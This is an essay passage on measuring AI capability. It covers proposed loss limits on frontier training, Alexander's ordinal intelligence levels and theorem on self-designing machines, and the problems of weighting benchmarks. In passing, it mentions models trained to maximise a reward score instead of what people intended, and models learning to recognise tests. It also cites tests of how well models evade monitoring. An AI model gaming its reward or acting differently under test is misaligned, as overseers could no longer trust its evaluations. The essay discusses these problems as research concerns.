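Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published a loss curve for Anthropic's models and offered to work on shared measures. The curve runs from the first Claude to Anthropic's latest internal models, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). Each company measures loss on its own data, so we can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights.

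Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His main objection to using it as a limit is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model attempts tasks and developers reward its successes. To show how much this leaves out, he compares loss with AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. The figures here are from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*:

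| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher on AECI. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their AECI scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

Pachocki had acknowledged that reasoning before answering greatly improves what a model can do but doesn't lower its perplexity. He could reply that o3 only brought out latent abilities of GPT-4o, and that a limit ought to apply to a model's potential, since nobody knows what later training might bring out. That is a reasonable argument for tracking loss, but the figures above show that loss fails as a ranking of finished models, and these models aren't rare exceptions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*,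 notes that OpenAI's losses hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all the progress in that time came from later training.

Models from different companies are also hard to compare because developers divide text into tokens differently. One model might split a file into 250 tokens and average 1 bit per token, or 250 bits in total. Another might split it into 200 tokens and average 1.2 bits per token, or 240 bits in total. The second compresses the file better but has the higher perplexity. Microsoft could report a directly comparable loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model only because it used OpenAI's test data and way of dividing text. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests that companies may need to report bits per byte instead, which would make the two models in the example directly comparable.

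### Equal falls in loss

A fall of 0.1 in loss always saves the same number of bits on the same text, but it doesn't always bring the same gain in ability. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

No model can reach a loss of zero, because some of what people write is unpredictable, and nobody knows the lowest loss possible. If it is 0.6, a fall from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the avoidable error. If it is 0.3, the same fall removes about a sixth. Pachocki expects that as models approach this minimum, smaller and smaller gains in perplexity will bring larger and larger gains in intelligence. If so, a chart of losses could flatten while the models' abilities improved faster and faster.

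The OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak describes how perplexity could play a part in self-improvement. Clever ideas lower the loss, models with lower losses are better, and better models have more clever ideas. Pachocki thinks this could produce a rapid series of advances in pretraining as early as 2027. But a model's present loss doesn't determine how fast this happens. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, but o3 might well be more useful as a researcher. How quickly the next model improves also depends on computing power and experiments. The losses of OpenAI's models fell steeply in 2026, and Pachocki attributes most of that drop to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation.

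### When a developer wants a worse score

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Pachocki can answer that research teams have tried to lower perplexity for years and have kept getting more capable models by doing so. But those teams wanted better models, and low perplexity on unseen text was hard to fake.

A limit on loss reverses the incentive, because a developer close to the limit would want to report a high loss while building the most capable model it could. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Kaplan warns that developers can shift the reported loss by rearranging the training or reformatting the test. For instance, if the test consisted of computer code, a company could leave most code out of pretraining and teach it afterwards. The company would report a high loss, but its finished model might still be excellent at programming.

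Even a developer that reported its loss honestly would have a reason to spend less on pretraining and more on reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers this dangerous, because a badly designed reward can teach a model to maximise its score instead of doing what people intended. He cites Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where a lower score is better. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67, so misbehaviour decreased as the pretrained models got larger. Kaplan adds that models are getting better at recognising tests, which makes this evidence hard to interpret.

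He would rather combine several measures, including the ECI, tests of how well a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also suggests that outside auditors work inside the companies, and that companies wait before using a new model to build its successor.

If the companies used several measures, they would have to agree on how to combine them. Suppose they set limits at a loss of 0.88 and an AECI of 145. GPT-4.5 is past only the loss limit, and o3 is past only the AECI limit. A rule that stops developers when a model crosses either limit would stop both models, while a rule that requires crossing both limits would stop neither.

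## Ordinal numbers as levels of intelligence

Loss and AECI are ordinary numbers, like nearly every score that researchers have proposed for minds. In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019), Samuel Alexander, a researcher at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, suggests using infinite ordinals instead. Ordinals extend counting beyond the whole numbers, so after 0, 1, 2, 3 and all the rest comes the first infinite ordinal, ω (omega), then ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. They are different from Stevens's ordinal scales, which give only rank. Alexander uses his measure to prove a theorem about machines that design other machines, and he takes the theorem as evidence against an intelligence explosion.

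### Counting with programs

Alexander builds the ordinals out of short computer programs. The first program stops immediately without printing anything and stands for 0. The second prints the text of the first and stands for 1. The third prints the text of the second and stands for 2. In general, a program stands for the smallest ordinal greater than those of all the programs it prints.

Now take a program with a loop that prints all of these, one after another, forever. Its outputs stand for 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, so it stands for the smallest ordinal above every whole number, which is ω. The program itself is only one line long. A program that prints that line stands for ω + 1, and the series continues:

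| What the program prints | Ordinal it stands for |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| The program for 0 | 1 |
| The programs for 0, 1, 2, … | ω |
| The program for ω | ω + 1 |
| The programs for ω, ω + 1, ω + 2, … | ω·2 |
| The programs for ω, ω·2, ω·3, … | ω² |
| The programs for ω, ω², ω³, … | ω^ω |

Someone could keep writing programs for ω·3, ω·4, ω·5 and so on without ever reaching ω². To reach it, they have to notice the pattern and write one program that produces the whole series. Alexander conjectures that each leap of this kind takes more intelligence than the ones before it.

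Some programs don't stand for any ordinal. A program that prints itself, for example, would need an ordinal above its own. To count as an ordinal program, a program must meet a condition on every chain that goes from it to one of its outputs, then to one of that program's outputs, and so on. Each chain must reach, after finitely many steps, a program that prints nothing. No computer program can list all the ordinal programs and nothing else, because it would then be an ordinal program itself and would have to appear on its own list.

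An agent's level is the smallest ordinal greater than the ordinals of all the programs it can know to be ordinal programs. An agent that recognised only the programs for whole numbers would be at level ω. Alexander's agents are idealised in that they never believe anything false, draw every logical conclusion from what they know, and have unlimited time to do so.

To connect these agents to real ones, he imagines ordering a machine to state every fact it knows in a certain mathematical language, and then cutting off its sensory input. Some machines would disobey, perhaps by deliberately stating that 1 = 0, and he assigns levels only to those that obey.

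The measure covers knowledge of one branch of mathematics. In *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (2020), Alexander says "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name for it, and that intelligence may have many dimensions. He still thinks naming large ordinals takes creativity and skill at spotting patterns. But a machine could be excellent at medicine and hopeless at ordinals, so the level alone is a poor way to rank machines.

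### An endless series below a ceiling

Alexander sees no reason why an endless series of agents, each clearly more intelligent than the one before, must eventually overtake every other agent. He imagines a master agent that spends eternity designing better and better agents but always keeps them less intelligent than itself.

If "clearly more intelligent" means at least one point higher, an ordinary scale can't represent an endless series of agents, each clearly more intelligent than the last, and a master more intelligent than all of them. If the first agent scores 10 and the master scores 1,000, the 992nd agent has to score at least 1,001. If the master's score is raised, a later agent will still pass it. Ordinals can represent both, because the agents can take the levels 1, 2, 3 and so on, while the master stays at ω, which is above every finite level.

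The running times of computer programs are a real example of this structure. A program whose running time grows as *n*² gets much slower than one whose time grows as *n*, and *n*³ is worse again. The series goes on forever, but 2ⁿ eventually outgrows every member of it. In *The Archimedean trap* (2020), Alexander proves that no real-valued scale with a fixed minimum step can fit a structure of this kind. He says only that it is "plausible" that intelligence has this structure.

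An ordinary scale can put all these agents in the right order if its steps shrink. We could give the agents in the series 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, and give the master 1. Some real-valued scale can always order the agents correctly, because there are no more possible programs than whole numbers. But Alexander points out that later scores get so close together that the smallest measurement error hides the differences. The series then appears to show diminishing returns, even though every agent is clearly better than the last.

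A forecaster who saw only those scores would think that progress had stalled. But this problem arises only with an endless series of machines. The machines people actually build form a finite list, which always fits on an ordinary scale with steps of at least one point.

### Knowing another agent's code

Alexander says that one agent totally endorses another if it knows the other's code and knows that everything the other believes is true. His main theorem is that the endorsing agent always has the higher level.

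1. A writes a program that would run B forever, with orders to list every ordinal program it can recognise, and would print each one. A has B's code, so it can simply paste the code in. It never has to run the program.
2. A knows that B believes only truths, so A knows that the new program prints nothing except ordinal programs.
3. A program that prints only ordinal programs is an ordinal program too, so A knows that the new program is one.
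4. The new program stands for the smallest ordinal above everything B can list. That is B's level.
5. A's level is above the ordinal of every program that A recognises, so it is above B's level.

For example, if B recognises only the programs for whole numbers, the new program stands for ω, and A's level is at least ω + 1.

Suppose now that B endorses a third agent, which endorses a fourth, and so on. The level falls at every step, and ordinals can't keep falling forever. A step down from ω lands on some whole number, perhaps a trillion, and then at most a trillion steps remain. A step down from ω·2 may land on ω plus a trillion, which leaves at most a trillion steps before the chain has to drop to a whole number. Larger ordinals allow more complicated descents, but every descent ends. So no infinite chain of endorsements exists, although the theorem sets no limit on how long a finite chain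 can be.

An agent can't endorse itself either, because its level would have to be higher than itself. The logician William Reinhardt had already proved in 1985 that an idealised machine can't know both its own code and that it is truthful.

### Must a designer know that its successor is truthful?

Alexander applies the theorem to machines that design better machines. A machine that designs a successor presumably knows its code. It also wants the successor to be intelligent, so it should make sure the successor doesn't believe mathematical falsehoods. If the machine then knows that the successor is truthful, it endorses the successor, so the successor's level is lower than its own. Alexander concludes that an intelligence explosion is at least not "a foregone conclusion". He adds that readers who reject his measure should still accept that a chain of endorsements has to end.

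The weak step in the argument is the move from wanting a truthful successor to knowing that the successor is truthful. A truthful machine could print an exact copy of itself, which would be just as intelligent by any measure. But the machine can't know that the copy is truthful, because it would then know the same about itself. Alexander discusses this case and accepts that the machine can make the copy without endorsing it.

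A designer can even build a successor on a higher level than its own. Suppose a truthful machine that knows its own code makes a copy and adds the belief that a program listing every ordinal program the original can recognise is itself an ordinal program. Because the original is truthful, the added belief is true, and it puts the copy on a higher level. The copy can then do the same, and so on forever. Every machine in the sequence is truthful and on a higher level than the one before. None of them can be certain that its successor is truthful, but each can still build it. So the theorem limits what a designer can know about its successor, and this limits what it can build only if it refuses to build anything it can't be certain is truthful.

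### Trained systems

Engineers who train a language model have its code in the sense that the theorem requires, because the first step of the proof is to paste the code into another program, which doesn't require understanding it. But they don't know that the model is truthful. Language models sometimes assert false mathematics, so strictly speaking they don't have a level, and developers find out how good they are by testing them. Goertzel writes in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* that each generation of coding agents already helps to build the next. The theorem doesn't apply to that process, because nobody involved knows that the next generation will believe only truths.

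Alexander points out that randomness in training isn't enough to escape the theorem. Suppose a designer knows that its method will produce one of 50 possible successors, and that the result will be truthful. It must then know that all 50 are truthful, because any of them could be the result. So all 50 have lower levels than the designer.

### Lessons from the world

After it is built, a successor can read books and run experiments, and it may learn about ordinals its designer had never heard of. Alexander replies that at any moment the successor will have made only finitely many observations, and that we could tell the designer what they were. The designer would then rank above its successor again.

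This is true if the designer also knows that the successor drew only true conclusions from those observations. If the successor believed a mathematics textbook, for example, the designer has to know that the textbook is right. Even then, the reply compares the successor with a designer that has learned the same things. The successor may have started below its designer and later passed the level the designer had when it built the successor. If every generation learns more than the last, the machines in use could keep rising in level, although each would rank below an equally well-informed ancestor.

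### Unlimited time

An agent's level depends on what it would eventually work out given unlimited time, so running the same agent a thousand times faster doesn't change its level. Alexander accepts that a successor may be better at solving problems than its designer and faster, perhaps too fast for the designer to feasibly simulate. The designer could still have the higher level, even if it needed longer than the age of the universe to recognise an ordinal that its successor recognises in a minute.

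He compares such a family of machines to a game in which a player cuts heads off a hydra that seems to grow with each cut but always dies if the player keeps going. In the same way, each generation of machines might look more capable than the last while its knowledge of ordinals shrank. Anyone who watched such machines design faster computers and win Nobel prizes would call it an intelligence explosion. The game can also last an extremely long time, far beyond the years or decades that people who worry about an explosion usually have in mind.

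### Designers that keep secrets

Alexander points out an exception. Suppose two machines design a third together, and each writes half of the code and hides it from the other. If they trust each other, they may both know that the new machine is truthful, but neither knows its full code, so the theorem doesn't apply. The new machine could then have a higher level than either designer.

Alexander sees a parallel with the Knight-Darwin law in biology, which says that no line of organisms can go on forever with only one parent in each generation. In his later paper, he tentatively concludes from this that researchers who want robust AI might build many different systems that can design new ones together, while people who fear losing control might prefer to build only one. He also notes a limit on the exception: if a single machine designed both parents and can work out the grandchild's code and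 truthfulness from theirs, the grandchild's level is below its grandparent's.

Suppose the two designers later show each other their code. The new machine hasn't changed, but by the theorem it now ranks below both of them. They now have the full code of a machine they already trust, so they can write the program from the first step of the proof, which raises their own levels above the machine's. The secrecy had only kept the designers from learning as much as they could from their own creation, without affecting how good it was.

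### Levels based on growth rates

Alexander later worked with Hibbard on a measure that depends on what agents do. It builds on Hibbard's prediction game, in which an agent's level depends on how much computing time its opponents use. Their paper, *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate*, looks for better ways to label those levels.

No scale of real numbers can give faster-growing functions higher scores and also have no upper limit. If one did, we could pick functions that score above 1, above 2, above 3 and so on. But we can always construct another function that eventually outgrows all of them, and its score would have to be above every whole number, which is impossible for a real number.

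One alternative is to classify agents with the notation that computer scientists use for running times. An agent belongs to the *n*² class if it learns to predict every opponent whose running time grows no faster than *n*², ignoring constant factors. That agent also belongs to the *n* class, so the notation places agents in nested classes instead of giving each a single score. Growth rates can also be labelled with ordinals. In one scheme, ω stands for *n*, ω·2 for 2*n*, ω² for *n*² and ω^ω for *n*ⁿ. A second scheme uses functions that grow much faster, so it covers stronger agents but distinguishes less finely between weaker ones. An agent that masters every level in a scheme scores infinity. Extending the scheme requires choices that become harder to justify as the ordinals get larger.

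These levels are probably related to Alexander's original ones. An agent can play the game by going through the fast-growing functions it knows and guessing that each is a limit on its opponent's running time. The most natural way to find such functions is to use large ordinals, so an agent that knows larger ordinals should beat slower opponents.

### Letting environments vote

Alexander has also tried comparing agents without giving them any score. In *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), he treats environments as voters. Each environment casts one vote for whichever agent earns more reward in it, whether the margin is 10,000 points or 0.00001.

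Someone then has to decide which groups of environments are big enough to win the election. Simple majority voting can produce cycles. With three voters, A can beat B, B can beat C and C can beat A, each by two votes to one. To prevent this, Alexander requires that if two groups are each big enough to win, the voters who belong to both are also enough to win. He also requires that exactly one side wins whenever the voters split in two. If there are finitely many voters, these rules make one of them a dictator, as in a famous theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. With infinitely many voters, the rules can be satisfied without a dictator by using what logicians call free ultrafilters.

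Any free ultrafilter gives a total order of all agents, but logicians have proved that nobody can write down such an ultrafilter. If agent A wins in every even-numbered environment and agent B wins in every odd-numbered one, some free ultrafilters rank A higher and others rank B higher, and we can't specify one to check its ranking.

The method also gives no weight to any finite set of environments, so an agent could fail every task anyone has ever set and still rank first. Universal intelligence has nearly the opposite fault, since it gives most of the weight to a few simple environments.

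The ranking also gives no credit to a team for combining the strengths of its two members. Suppose A is better whenever the first thing an agent observes is an even number, and B is better whenever it is odd. A team that looks at the first number and then lets the better member play would do at least as well as either member in every environment. But either the even environments or the odd ones are enough to win the election. If the even ones are, the team ties with A, because it does exactly what A does there. Alexander proves that a team of this kind always ties with one of its members, and the ranking never puts it below either.

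Alexander values the method because he can prove theorems about it, but admits that Elo ratings are far more practical. *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the same voting rule because the infinite sums in universal intelligence are too unwieldy for its proofs.

### The Garden of Eden

Alexander and Pedersen, in *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence*, use free ultrafilters to repair universal intelligence itself. They describe an environment like the Garden of Eden, where an agent gets one point at the start and loses it for good if it ever takes a forbidden action. One agent has a 1 per cent chance of taking that action on each turn, and another has a 99 per cent chance. After 100 turns, the first has about a 37 per cent chance of still having its point, while the second has practically none. Over infinitely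 many turns, though, both have an expected reward of zero.

Alexander and Pedersen then choose a reference machine on which all the other environments cancel out for these two agents. A version of universal intelligence that allows negative rewards gives both agents a score of 0. To separate them, they use hyperreal numbers, which include numbers that are infinitely small but not zero. In effect, the comparison depends on which agent is ahead after each turn. The more careful agent is ahead after every turn, so it gets the higher score, although the difference is smaller than any positive real number.

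Alexander and Pedersen admit that the reference machine is contrived. They conjecture that similar paradoxes exist on more familiar machines, but the sums are too hard to check. They also accept that the paradox would disappear if later rewards counted for less, though Legg and Hutter chose not to discount them. Discounting would need only ordinary real numbers, as would comparing the agents after any fixed number of turns. The difficulty comes from infinite time, as it does with the designer that has forever to think about ordinals.

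## Whether minds can be ranked on one line

A mind can be strong at proofs, average at conversation and poor at recognising faces. To combine these abilities into one number, somebody has to decide how much each one counts. The proposed measures differ mostly in how they choose these weights.

| Measure | What it combines | What sets the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Environments | Program length on a chosen machine |
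| General factor (g) | Mental tests | Correlations among the people tested |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Benchmarks | The curves that best fit known scores |
| Time horizon | Timed tasks | Which tasks METR includes |
| Perplexity | Tokens of text | The mix of text in the sample |
| Alexander's levels | Knowledge of ordinals | Everything else counts for nothing |

A mind that dominates another scores higher whatever weights we choose. If dominance were common, the choice of measure would hardly matter.

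### How often one mind dominates another

Suppose we pick two minds at random and compare them on ten unrelated abilities. Each mind has an even chance of being ahead on any one ability, so its chance of being ahead on all ten is 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Either mind could be the one ahead, so the chance that one of them leads on all ten is 2 in 1,024, or about 0.2 per cent. The chance would be 25 per cent with three abilities and about 1 in 524,000 with twenty.

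Real abilities tend to correlate, which makes dominance much more common. Suppose each ability depends equally on a general level and on something specific to that ability, so that any two abilities correlate at 0.5. A mind then leads on all ten if its general lead is larger than the worst of its ten specific deficits. The general lead and the ten deficits are random gaps of the same typical size, so each of the eleven is equally likely to be the largest, and the chance that it is the general lead is 1 in 11. Either mind could be the one that leads, so one dominates the other in 2 pairs out of 11, or 18 per cent.

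The same model, with bell-shaped distributions, gives these figures for ten abilities:

| Correlation between any two abilities | Pairs in which one mind dominates |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% |
| 0.3 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 18% |
| 0.7 | 35% |
| 0.9 | 61% |

Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds. If AI systems fitted this model, we could rank about a third of pairs at that correlation without choosing how to weight the benchmarks. But the correlation comes from systems released over several years. Systems released in the same month have similar general ability, so their specific strengths and weaknesses matter more.

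If one mind's average lead over another is large enough, it will probably dominate the other, meaning that it leads on every ability. Suppose we compare two minds on ten abilities, and the better mind's lead varies independently from one ability to the next. If its average lead equals one standard deviation of that variation, it has an 18 per cent chance of leading on all ten. The chance rises to 79 per cent with an average lead of two standard deviations, and to 99 per cent with three. So we should expect Good's ultraintelligent machine to dominate people, but today's leading AI models not to dominate each other.

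### Two leaders with different strengths

The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) combines about ten tests into an "Intelligence Index". On 4 September 2026 it ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second. Five days later it reported a tie at 53 points, after replacing two of the tests. The new tests together had 15 per cent of the weight. Astra did better on both, while Fable did better on long office projects and scientific programming. Neither model is better on every test, so almost any further change to the weights would break the tie.

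GPT-6 Astra also does worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on some tests. It scored six points higher on the index, but about 45 Elo points lower on GDPval-AA, a test based on work in 44 occupations. On DeepSWE, a programming test, it scored 68 per cent to Sol's 72. GDPval-AA's weight in the index fell from 20 per cent in June to 10 per cent in September. At the June weight, Astra's lead on the index would probably have been smaller.

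In January, according to The Decoder, the index gave equal weight to four categories: agents, programming, science and general ability. By September, agents and general ability counted for 30 per cent each, and programming and science for 20 per cent each. Artificial Analysis wanted more realistic tasks and more private questions, which developers can't train their models on. Those are good reasons to change the index, but they don't determine whether agents should count for 30 per cent or 35.

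In November the firm ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second overall, behind Claude Fable 5.2. Fable leads only at its maximum effort setting. One setting lower, the top models tie at 62, as Mowshowitz notes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. In OpenAI's own figures, reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), Astra scores 5.5 percentage points higher than Fable on a test of professional work and passes a legal test more than twice as often.

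Yet in the firm's test of factual knowledge, Astra guessed on 59 per cent of the questions it didn't answer correctly. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4 per cent in October. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) defines this rate as the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that aren't correct, including partial answers and refusals. A model that refused every question would have a perfect rate of zero, so we also need to know how many questions a model gets right.

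Suppose one model answers 60 per cent of questions correctly and guesses at Astra's rate on the rest, so it is wrong on 23.6 per cent of all questions. A second, more cautious model answers 40 per cent correctly and guesses at Argon's rate on the rest, so it is wrong on 2.4 per cent. If we count only correct answers, the first model leads by 20 points. If we subtract wrong answers from correct ones, the second leads by 37.6 to 36.4.

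The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on what the model is for. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that a model should never make up facts, but that an attempt at new computer code can be useful even if it might not work. A doctor and a programmer could therefore use the same results and rank the models differently. Under the September weights, guessing accounts for only 5 per cent of the index. If the firm scores guessing as 100 minus the rate, the difference between 59 and 4 per cent changes the index by less than three points.

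### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems show why we can't avoid choosing weights by giving every possible problem the same weight. The best-known one, published by David Wolpert and William Macready in 1997, concerns methods that search a finite set for the best option without trying any option twice. All such methods perform equally well on average across every possible assignment of values to the options. Wolpert had already proved similar theorems about learning from examples.

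Suppose there are three boxes, each of which may or may not contain a prize, so there are eight possible arrangements. A simple searcher opens the boxes from left to right. A more elaborate one opens the middle box first, then the left box if it found a prize and the right box if it didn't. Each finds at least one prize in its first two boxes in six of the eight arrangements. So would any other searcher, even one trying to avoid prizes, because when all arrangements count equally, the contents of the opened boxes give no information about the rest.

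The theorem rules out a ranking based on an unweighted average over all problems. Some minds can still be better than others in the world we live in, because it has patterns, and which searcher does better depends on those patterns. Suppose prizes always come in adjacent pairs, so the only arrangements are left and middle or middle and right. The elaborate searcher then finds a prize on its first try every time, while the simple one needs 1.5 tries on average. If there is instead a single prize, always at one end, the simple searcher needs two tries on average and the elaborate one needs 2.5.

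In 2001, Schumacher, Vose and Whitley showed that the theorem holds for a set of equally weighted problems exactly when shuffling the values among the options always produces another problem in the set. The adjacent pairs fail this condition, because shuffling can put the prizes at the two ends. Most sets of realistic problems would fail it too. If we shuffled the pixels in a photograph, for example, the result would almost never look like another photograph.

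In his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, the AI researcher François Chollet cited the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that intelligence makes sense only in relation to particular problems. Yudkowsky replied that our universe is highly ordered, so a mind can be good at a vast range of real problems without being good at every logically possible one. Both points seem right. A ranking has to be relative to some set of problems, but that set can include nearly everything people care about.

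### Tasks as voters

If we can't agree on weights, we might rank the systems on each task and then combine the rankings as in an election, with each task as a voter. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow studied rules that turn any combination of votes on three or more candidates into a consistent overall ranking. He required that if all voters prefer one candidate to another, the overall ranking does too, and that whether A ranks above B depends only on how voters rank A against B. He proved that the only rules that meet these conditions make one voter a dictator.

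A dictator among tasks would be a single benchmark that decides the whole ranking, which defeats the purpose of having several. So a rule for combining benchmark rankings has to give up something else. A common rule is to average each system's places. Suppose A beats B on three tasks out of five. A's average place is 1.4 and B's is 1.6, so A leads. Then somebody adds model C:

| | Three tasks | Two tasks | Average place |
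|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 3rd | 1.8 |
| B | 2nd | 1st | 1.6 |
| C | 3rd | 2nd | 2.6 |

B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed and C loses to B on every task. A developer could move B up the table by entering a slightly worse copy of B.

Averaging scores instead of places avoids this, since C's scores can't affect the averages of A and B. But it requires a point on one test to be worth a known number of points on another. In 1970, Amartya Sen proved that Arrow's result still holds for numerical scores if each voter's scale has its own arbitrary zero and unit. Benchmarks often have this problem. The Artificial Analysis index combines percentages with Elo ratings, so someone has to decide how many Elo points equal one percentage point, which is another choice of weights.

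Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt applied Arrow's theorem to AI benchmarks in 2024, treating models as candidates and tasks as voters. They studied seven benchmarks that combine scores and eleven that combine rankings. For each, they measured how much the tasks disagreed about the order of the models and how far the overall ranking could shift under changes that ought to be irrelevant, such as adding weak models. Benchmarks whose tasks disagreed more had less stable overall rankings.

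A broad measure of general intelligence needs tasks that differ from each other, which makes conflicting rankings more likely. A benchmark made of near-identical tasks gives a stable ranking but covers little. When tasks mostly agree, as they would if they shared a strong general factor, Arrow's theorem still applies to the rule that combines their rankings, but the combinations that cause trouble seldom occur. A general factor therefore makes a single ranking more workable, even if the factor has no single cause.

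### Kelly, Chollet and Hanson

Some critics think people should stop looking for a single ranking. Kevin Kelly, a founder of the magazine *Wired*, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence isn't a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. He objects to drawing minds on a ladder, with insects near the bottom and people near the top. He says squirrels can remember where they hid thousands of acorns, which no person could do. He expects AI to produce many new kinds of mind, each better than people at some things and worse at others.

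Kelly's premise is plausible, but his conclusion is too strong. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a parody published in April 2017, uses similar reasoning to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a person, because size can mean height, weight or volume and so "larger" has no clear meaning. We may not be able to say whether a tall, thin person is larger than a short, heavy one, but an airliner is larger than both by all three measures. Similarly, a machine that was better than people at every mental task would be smarter than them, however many dimensions intelligence has.

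Chollet accepts that we can measure intelligence, but only relative to a chosen range of tasks. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defines it as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge, its experience and how different the new tasks are from what it has seen. A program that plays chess well after a billion practice games may therefore be less intelligent than a child who plays moderately well after ten. He also gives evidence that human intelligence is less general than people think. People are very good at finding a short route through a set of points, but they are worse at finding the longest route than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point.

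His definition measures learning instead of present skill, which is closer to what forecasters of self-improvement need. Thorstad suggests it as one way to quantify intelligence. It still produces a single number only after someone has chosen the tasks and weighted them.

Hanson's *The Betterness Explosion* (2011) raises a different objection, that no single discovery would improve all of a mind's abilities. Hanson imagines somebody who discovers a theory of betterness and uses it to improve his health, his jokes, his work and the theory itself, until he is soon better enough to rule the world. Nobody worries about this, because "better" describes what we want from many unrelated things, and no one discovery would improve them all. Hanson thinks "intelligent" is much the same. Calling a person, firm or machine intelligent means that it has many useful mental abilities, and making it smarter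 means improving them one by one. He allows that removing a handicap can improve many abilities at once, as when a drug that clouds someone's thinking wears off.

Hanson is right that a word for many abilities doesn't imply a single cause. But developers have since found ways to improve many abilities together. Hardy and colleagues found that the general factor in their benchmarks rose very consistently with model size. This improvement didn't come from a grand theory of intelligence, and training larger models takes months and a great deal of money, so this is far from a machine that transforms itself in days. Still, the finding shows that mental abilities have more in common than hair and jokes do. Hanson could call a small model's size a handicap, but that leaves open how many more such handicaps could be removed.

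### Chimpanzees and people

Defenders of a single scale often begin with animals. Hutter writes that people are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more than worms, and not just faster, even if we can't say exactly why. Chimpanzees and people separated only several million years ago, and their brains have much the same parts, yet only people have built cities and flown to the moon. This suggests to many people that we simply have more of something.

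Humans may not outperform chimpanzees on every mental task. In 2007, Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa flashed five numerals on a screen and then covered them with squares. After seeing the numerals for a fifth of a second, a young chimpanzee called Ayumu could touch the squares in numerical order, and he did better than university students. Later experimenters found that people could match him with enough practice.

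An exception like this hardly affects the ranking. Suppose people score 95 on nine tasks and 40 on a memory task, while chimpanzees score 10 on the nine and 60 on the memory task. People then lead unless the memory task has more than 81 per cent of the total weight, and few people would defend such a weighting. Among the leading AI models, however, changing the weights by a few percentage points can alter the order. We can therefore trust a ranking more if it would take a larger change in the weights to reverse it.

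A robust ranking doesn't explain what caused the gap, however. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes Hanson's summary of the case for a sudden explosion. According to Hanson, believers point out that humans can do many mental tasks and beat other primates, and that a common factor runs through human test scores. He replies that human and primate brains differ only modestly, and that humans won mainly by sharing culture. He adds that many separate parts of the brain contribute to each task, which could explain the common factor without a single cause. A reader complained that the sources Hanson cites are much weaker than his claims, and Muehlhauser agreed.

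Hanson thinks sharing culture has a threshold effect, so a small difference in brains could produce a large difference in results. Suppose each generation of one species invents ten useful skills and passes on 90 per cent of what it knows. Its total levels off at 100 skills. A second species invents skills at the same rate but passes on 99 per cent, so its total levels off at 1,000. An observer who judged the two species by their skills would think the second was ten times as clever, although both are equally inventive. If this is what happened to our ancestors, the gap between chimpanzees and people is weaker evidence of how much smarter a machine could become by redesigning its own mind.

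### Speed, numbers and quality

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who takes the prospect of an intelligence explosion seriously, distinguishes three forms of superintelligence rather than putting all superior minds on one line. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing system in many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

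Each form suits different problems. A fast mind helps when one step of reasoning has to follow another, and a large group helps when the work divides into parts. If nobody in the group can understand the problem, as no number of dogs could understand algebra, only a mind of higher quality helps. Bostrom thinks a quality superintelligence could solve problems that are practically out of reach for the other two forms. He also thinks that any of the three could eventually develop the technology to create the other two. They could still differ greatly in how long this took them.

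Collective intelligence also makes it unclear whose intelligence we are measuring. Hutter notes that ant colonies and beehives seem more intelligent than single ants and bees, but he sees no clear tendency for decisions to improve as more individuals take part. If a society of machines grew a thousandfold while each member stayed the same, an observer who measured individuals would report no progress, while one who treated the society as a single organism might report an intelligence explosion.

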